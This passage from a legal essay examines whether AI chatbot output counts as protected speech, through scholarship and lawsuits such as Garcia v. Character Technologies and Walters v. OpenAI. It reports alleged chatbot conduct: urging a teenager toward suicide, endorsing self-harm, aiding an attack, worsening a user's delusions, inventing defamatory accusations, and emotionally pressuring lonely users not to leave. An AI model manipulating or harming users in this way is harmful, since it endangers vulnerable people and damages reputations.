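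Sunstein and Salib also disagree about falsehoods. Sunstein applies the rules for human speakers, which protect many lies, and his reliance on listeners' rights implies that those lies stay protected when they come from AI. Salib answers that courts protect some false statements only to avoid deterring people from valuable speech as well. He argues that the government is free to discourage speech when the speaker has no rights. On this view, a law against deceptive AI output should easily survive a First Amendment challenge, provided that officials police only factual claims, not opinions.

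### No speaker, so no speech

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further than Salib and argue that virtually nothing the large general models produce is speech, because speech requires a human being who intends to convey something. They start from the black armbands that school pupils wore to protest against the Vietnam War. The First Amendment protected the armbands because the pupils meant something by them, and it would not protect scraps of the same cloth on a factory floor. They also argue that there is nothing to listen to when nobody is speaking, so a city that destroys a rock does not violate the First Amendment even if someone found the meaning of life in the rock's shape.

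Like Salib, Atkinson and colleagues separate generating output from using it, and they treat use as protected speech. They answer the argument that people need AI to write and do research by saying that nobody has a right to the best available tool, just as a sculptor has no free speech right to a machine gun, even if shooting marble produces impressive results.

Even so, they would give users some protection through a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, which in practice is close to Salib's test for tools. They think that if any rational reason were enough to justify suppressing output, officials could too easily invent one, and that output is likely to affect what people later say. A ban on AI criticism of the president would presumably fail intermediate scrutiny, because its purpose is to influence what citizens go on to say.

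Part of their paper is out of date because models can now do several of the things it says generative AI cannot do, a list that includes making significant innovations. But the legal argument depends on intent and human origin, and better performance does not establish either.

Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They argued that models produce text that statistically resembles their training data, without ideas, thoughts or creativity. They also warned that if output counts as speech, AI companies could use the First Amendment to resist product liability and privacy law.

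Salib shares some of their worry but rejects their premise. He points out that protesters who chant a common slogan are speaking, even though they are not being creative. Models can also solve problems that were not in their training data, so they do more than repeat it. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether a model is conscious, and Salib thinks the law can manage without an answer. A reader can test a hypothesis or weigh a political argument whether or not a person wrote it. This is also a good reply to the example of the rock, because a chatbot's case against a tariff contains claims that any reader of English can check, while the rock's meaning comes entirely from the person looking at it.

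In *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* (2021), written before ChatGPT existed, Lawrence Lessig warned that an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine to AI could have profound consequences for democracy, and he called for rethinking the doctrine. Salib considers a rethink unnecessary because he believes the existing rules on listeners and tools already leave enough room to regulate.

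### The case for protecting makers too

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson often treat AI output as its creators' speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), they also defended the interests of users, who rely on output for research and for their own writing. They thought AI should have full protection as a tool for speaking, as the internet and social media do. Salib would apply only intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate AI as a tool for speaking.

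Barthold describes an AI company as an editor that selects the training data, sets the aims of training and decides what the model should refuse. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold takes this as a sign that the public already thinks the company shapes the output. He does not think a company must choose each answer to have First Amendment protection. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where the paint would land, and the organisers of a Boston parade were protected although they let almost anyone march. Barthold's main recent authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on social media feeds.

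Atkinson and colleagues note that no large AI company has claimed its models' output as its own speech, and that Google tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views. A company that claimed every answer as its own speech would find it harder to deny responsibility for a libelous one.

The editorial argument is most convincing against a law that dictates a model's politics or tone, because such a law overrides the company's decision. It is less convincing as a defense of a weapons recipe that gets past the company's filters. In that case, Barthold would have to rely on listeners' rights, which he considers the stronger argument anyway.

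He has a useful case for that purpose in *Smith v. California* (1959). The Supreme Court held that a city could not make a bookseller liable for an obscene book regardless of whether he knew what was in it, because cautious booksellers would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to lawful ones. By the same reasoning, a strict rule on AI companies could lead them to block harmless answers. This is a better reply to Salib than most of Barthold's list because it shows how a rule about producing output can affect people who have done nothing wrong. It does not prove that every such rule is invalid. The bookseller in *Smith* also sold books by authors who had rights of their own.

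In September 2026 the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) brought together three advocates, who disagreed less with one another than the law professors do. Barthold, by then at the trade group NetChoice, said he "very deliberately" put the companies' rights third, after the right to receive information and the right to use tools for speech. He said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. This example works better against Salib than against Atkinson and colleagues, because Aristotle was a human who meant what he wrote.

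Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that the speech interests belong particularly to users. But she stressed that First Amendment protection has limits, and that someone will have to decide who is liable when a chatbot's information leads to harm. Different companies may have built the model, deployed it and supplied its safety system. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not. She also said that the largest danger was government control over the information and viewpoints people see.

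The camps disagree about laws that don't favour a viewpoint, such as bans on dangerous or false output. Few people in this debate would defend a law against chatbots criticising the president. Barthold argues, and Sunstein largely assumes, that readers have as much protection when the writer has no rights as when the writer has them. Salib thinks they have much less, and Atkinson and colleagues think they have little or none. The camps also disagree about whether a company's choices in training make the output its own speech. The answer could settle the dispute over readers' protection, because Salib accepts that courts protect listeners strongly when the speaker has rights too. A court that treated AI companies as editors could apply strict scrutiny to the chemical weapons law without interpreting *Mandel*.

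## How the framework fares with courts and with particular kinds of rule

The first court to consider whether AI output is speech did so in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida. Setzer had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after the chatbot urged him to come home to her. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

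Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that people have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", as Bomboy (2025) reported in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. This argument is close to Sunstein's own theory. Garcia's lawyers answered that words are speech only if a human meant to communicate something by them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

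### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

To win on Sunstein's theory, the company had to show that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech and that a chatbot's output is speech. Conway accepted the claim about users but was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech.

Conway compared the company's defense of its users' rights to that of a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue for the rights of young male customers. Sunstein had set aside the question of who may sue, and Conway's answer supports his argument because it lets a company bring its readers' claim. She also agreed with him that a chatbot has no rights of its own, citing the case of Blackie the Talking Cat.

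But a right to receive speech applies only if what is received is speech. Conway wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which are protected under *Brown*. She replied that the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas, and that the company had to show how a chatbot does the same. Sunstein's paper largely assumes that LLM output is speech.

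Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The majority in that case had treated a social media company's selection of posts as the company's own expression. Barrett agreed where an algorithm carries out a human decision, such as removing every post that supports a certain position. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or an AI tool left to determine which posts are "hateful". Perhaps no human has chosen to express anything in those cases. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like these doubtful examples.

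Clay Calvert criticized this reasoning in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He pointed out that Barrett was discussing how platforms choose among other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes something new. Barrett's doubts also concerned a company's rights as an editor, but Conway had just said that the rights at stake belonged to users. This objection is strong because, if readers have a right of their own, it should not matter whether an engineer chose the words.

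Eric Goldman, a law professor, was blunter. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that stringing words together is what speech is, and that the only real puzzle is who the speaker is. He also thought that by relying on its users' rights, the company gave up the stronger argument that it has speech rights itself. The approach did let it avoid admitting that it publishes the output, which could help it in a libel case.

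Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that leaving output unprotected would allow viewpoint-based restrictions on what people can get from chatbots. Sunstein shares this worry. Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, answered that the output does not communicate any person's thoughts.

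The decision is narrower than some accounts suggest. Conway insisted only that speech must be expressive, and she left open whether this output was. At that point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. Conway also agreed with the company that the test of intent belongs to cases about expressive conduct. Yet the Tech Justice Law Project, which also represented Garcia, summarised the decision as holding that the outputs lack the human intention that expression requires. Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) quoted Bergman calling it the first ruling that AI chat is not speech.

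Character Technologies sought permission for an immediate appeal. FIRE supported the request and warned that early rulings on a new technology can become the default for decades. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeals court had reviewed the question, according to *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026). Dobson Santiago would ask whether the words that reached the user carried meaning, rather than whether the machine spoke. A court that adopted this approach would supply the step missing from Sunstein's argument.

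### The suits that followed

No court appears to have decided the point since. In February 2026, a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge let another wrongful-death suit continue, but the issue was whether it should wait for parallel cases in state court, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

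The First Amendment is more directly at issue in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use free speech as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta.

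Calvert argues in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that a ruling protecting chatbot output as speech would defeat most of the negligence claims unless the plaintiffs could meet the demanding test for incitement.

*Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes *Doe v. OpenAI*, in which a woman asked a court to make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend's access and stop him from opening new accounts. She says that he stalked her while in a delusional state that ChatGPT made worse, and that he used it to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her. On Sunstein's theory, the order would restrict the man's right to read as well as his use of a writing tool. The 2017 decision that Sunstein quotes on places to "speak and listen" struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. An order against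 one man, based on proof of what he did, would be much narrower than that law, but a court would still have to ask whether a ban on all use was necessary.

The nearest thing to a ruling on Barrett's question was an August 2026 decision about social media. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors as an attack on their editorial choices, but Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than as the platforms' speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* criticises the decision for confusing the issue Barrett had raised.

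Chatbots also adapt to their users, so other judges could extend Davila's reasoning to them. That would weaken the argument that AI companies are editors more than it would weaken Sunstein's argument, which depends mainly on readers.

### Falsehoods and the maker's state of mind

In *Liars*, Sunstein argues that the First Amendment should protect a false statement unless the government can show that it threatens serious harm that a less restrictive measure would not prevent. He considers the speaker's state of mind and how large, likely and immediate the harm is. A chatbot has no state of mind that libel law can examine, so a plaintiff who sues an AI company has to look for fault in the people who built or ran the system.

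In May 2025, a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a different lawsuit, and the output included an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled money. Cason held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had replied that it could not open the link, and Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, as the ABA Journal reported. He never published it. Walters also had no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI had been careless, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

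OpenAI's win against Walters fits *Liars* well, because the falsehood reached only one reader, who did not believe it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) notes that OpenAI won on narrow grounds. The case would have been harder if the reader had seen no warning signs or had passed the story on to Walters's employer.

Cason applied ordinary libel law without deciding whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Her ruling supports Sunstein's view that old rules can handle new technology, but it doesn't settle his dispute with Salib.

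Eugene Volokh said in *AI And Free Speech*, a podcast with the law professor Jane Bambauer, that courts deciding whether a company was at fault should look at what its employees knew. If someone tells OpenAI about a specific libel and it does nothing to block it, OpenAI may be knowingly or recklessly spreading a falsehood. A plaintiff who is a private person might only need to show careless design. Bambauer worried that people could exploit such a system to remove accurate information about themselves, and that companies might block useful answers along with false ones.

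A 2026 complaint against Google and X, described in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), takes the approach Volokh suggested. The plaintiff, Grybniak, says that the companies' AI systems generated statements that he had committed securities fraud, and continued to do so after he reported the error. He had settled a civil case under provisions that did not require proof of fraud. Notice does not solve everything, because someone at the company must understand the difference between two kinds of securities violation to decide whether a report like his is correct.

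Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, makes a more unusual argument in *Starbuck v. Google*. As a public figure, he has to meet the stricter *Sullivan* standard of fault, and he is trying to do so with the chatbot's own statements about Google, according to Calvert (2026) in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Those statements are weak evidence by themselves because a chatbot that fabricates crimes can also fabricate a confession, so a court should want documents or testimony from people at Google. The suit was still unresolved when Calvert wrote in September 2026.

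### Deepfakes and nudification tools

California's election laws test Sunstein's view that a ban on deepfakes is content-neutral. AB 2839, enacted in September 2024, targeted deceptive altered media about elections, including fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It was closer to the narrower ban Sunstein proposed in 2020 than to the flat ban he discusses in the AI paper.

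Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to parody one of her campaign advertisements, challenged the law. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of it in October 2024. He treated the law as content-based, applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had not drawn it narrowly enough. In August 2025, he struck it down. The ruling supports the objection that Sunstein's neutral label does not fit laws of this kind.

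Mendez also rejected AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, so that decision has little bearing on Sunstein's theory. Both judgments came from a trial court and do not bind judges elsewhere.

Minnesota's law bans "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. The case had just begun when Masnick (2026), in one of Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* posts, called the apps harmful but the law far too broad. He stressed that the law is not limited to images of children, and he thought a narrow ban on AI-generated sexual images of children might have survived.

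Sunstein might also call a ban on such tools content-neutral, but a court could easily disagree, because the ban applies to a tool based on what its pictures show.

The law could still survive. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny to an earlier state law against sharing private sexual images without consent, and upheld it. Masnick sets out the limits the judges relied on. That law defined the images precisely, punished only intentional sharing without consent, and made exceptions for purposes including medical treatment, matters of public interest and scientific research. Careful drafting may therefore matter more than Sunstein's classification. The 2020 decision also concerned people who shared images, while xAI's case concerns a company whose tool makes them. Salib would give the state more room to regulate making the images than sharing them.

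### Labels

Sunstein's reliance on listeners' rights suggests a case for requiring AI labels, because a label gives readers useful information about the output and leaves it available to them. He does not analyse compelled disclosure in his paper.

Helen Norton made this argument in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018). She proposed letting the government require truthful disclosure that a message came from a machine, because people use a message's source to judge whether to trust it. She noted that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld laws requiring political donors and speakers to identify themselves. She accepted that anonymity sometimes serves listeners too, for example when a whistle-blower fears retaliation.

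The argument works best when a rule requires a company to describe its own product. California requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The notice is short and factual, so a court could probably uphold the requirement under *Zauderer*.

A label on a person's own political satire is different. AB 2839 allowed parody only if it carried a disclosure, in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Mendez found that in Kohls's case the notice would fill the whole screen and drown out the joke. At that early stage, he left in place a separate requirement for a spoken disclosure in altered audio recordings. His ruling suggests that a less intrusive label might be upheld, but it does not establish that government may require one on every work made with AI, including a film whose director used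 AI for a single background.

### Manipulation

The AI paper does not analyse manipulation either, though Sunstein has written about it at length elsewhere. In his book *Manipulation* (2025), which covers generative AI, he treats manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. A chatbot can manipulate someone without saying anything false. For example, a companion character that pleads with a lonely user not to leave may make no factual claim, so fraud laws would not cover it. After *Chiles*, courts are unlikely to accept manipulation as a new category of unprotected speech.

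Sunstein is cautious about a general ban on manipulation. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft* (2021), he warned that a legal right not to be manipulated could be too vague and broad, and he preferred to start by prohibiting particular practices. For AI, this approach would favour a rule against hiding a subscription's cancel button over a rule against emotionally manipulative conversation.

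Norton argues more broadly that if the First Amendment protects machine speech because it is valuable to listeners, government may also restrict that speech to protect listeners from speakers who have more power or information. One of her examples is advertising law, which already works this way by leaving misleading claims unprotected. Her other example, the regulation of professional advice, is weaker now that the Supreme Court has ruled for the counsellor in *Chiles*.

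Norton's argument also fits deception better than manipulation. She lists manipulation among the dangers of cheap machine speech, but not among the harms that government may regulate, which she gives as "coercion, deception, and discrimination". A court can check whether a statement is false much more easily than it can tell when persuasion has bypassed someone's judgement, and a government with the power to decide the latter could use it against persuasion it disliked. Goldman cites an Illinois ruling that rejected claims about addiction to the game platform Roblox. The judge thought "addictive" was just another way of calling the games engaging.

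Goldman was uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive output that the listener was allegedly addicted to. Sunstein's theory has the same difficulty, because it depends on whether people want to hear the speech, and someone under a chatbot's influence may very much want to hear more.

Conway avoided the problem in *Garcia* by treating Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, poor tools for reporting problems, and characters that behaved like human beings. Goldman calls the distinction between design and expression illusory. Dobson Santiago defends it but admits that it is weakest where a system holds a teenager's attention through intimate, manipulative language. Removing a character's human mannerisms would change what the character says, while adding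 an age check would not.
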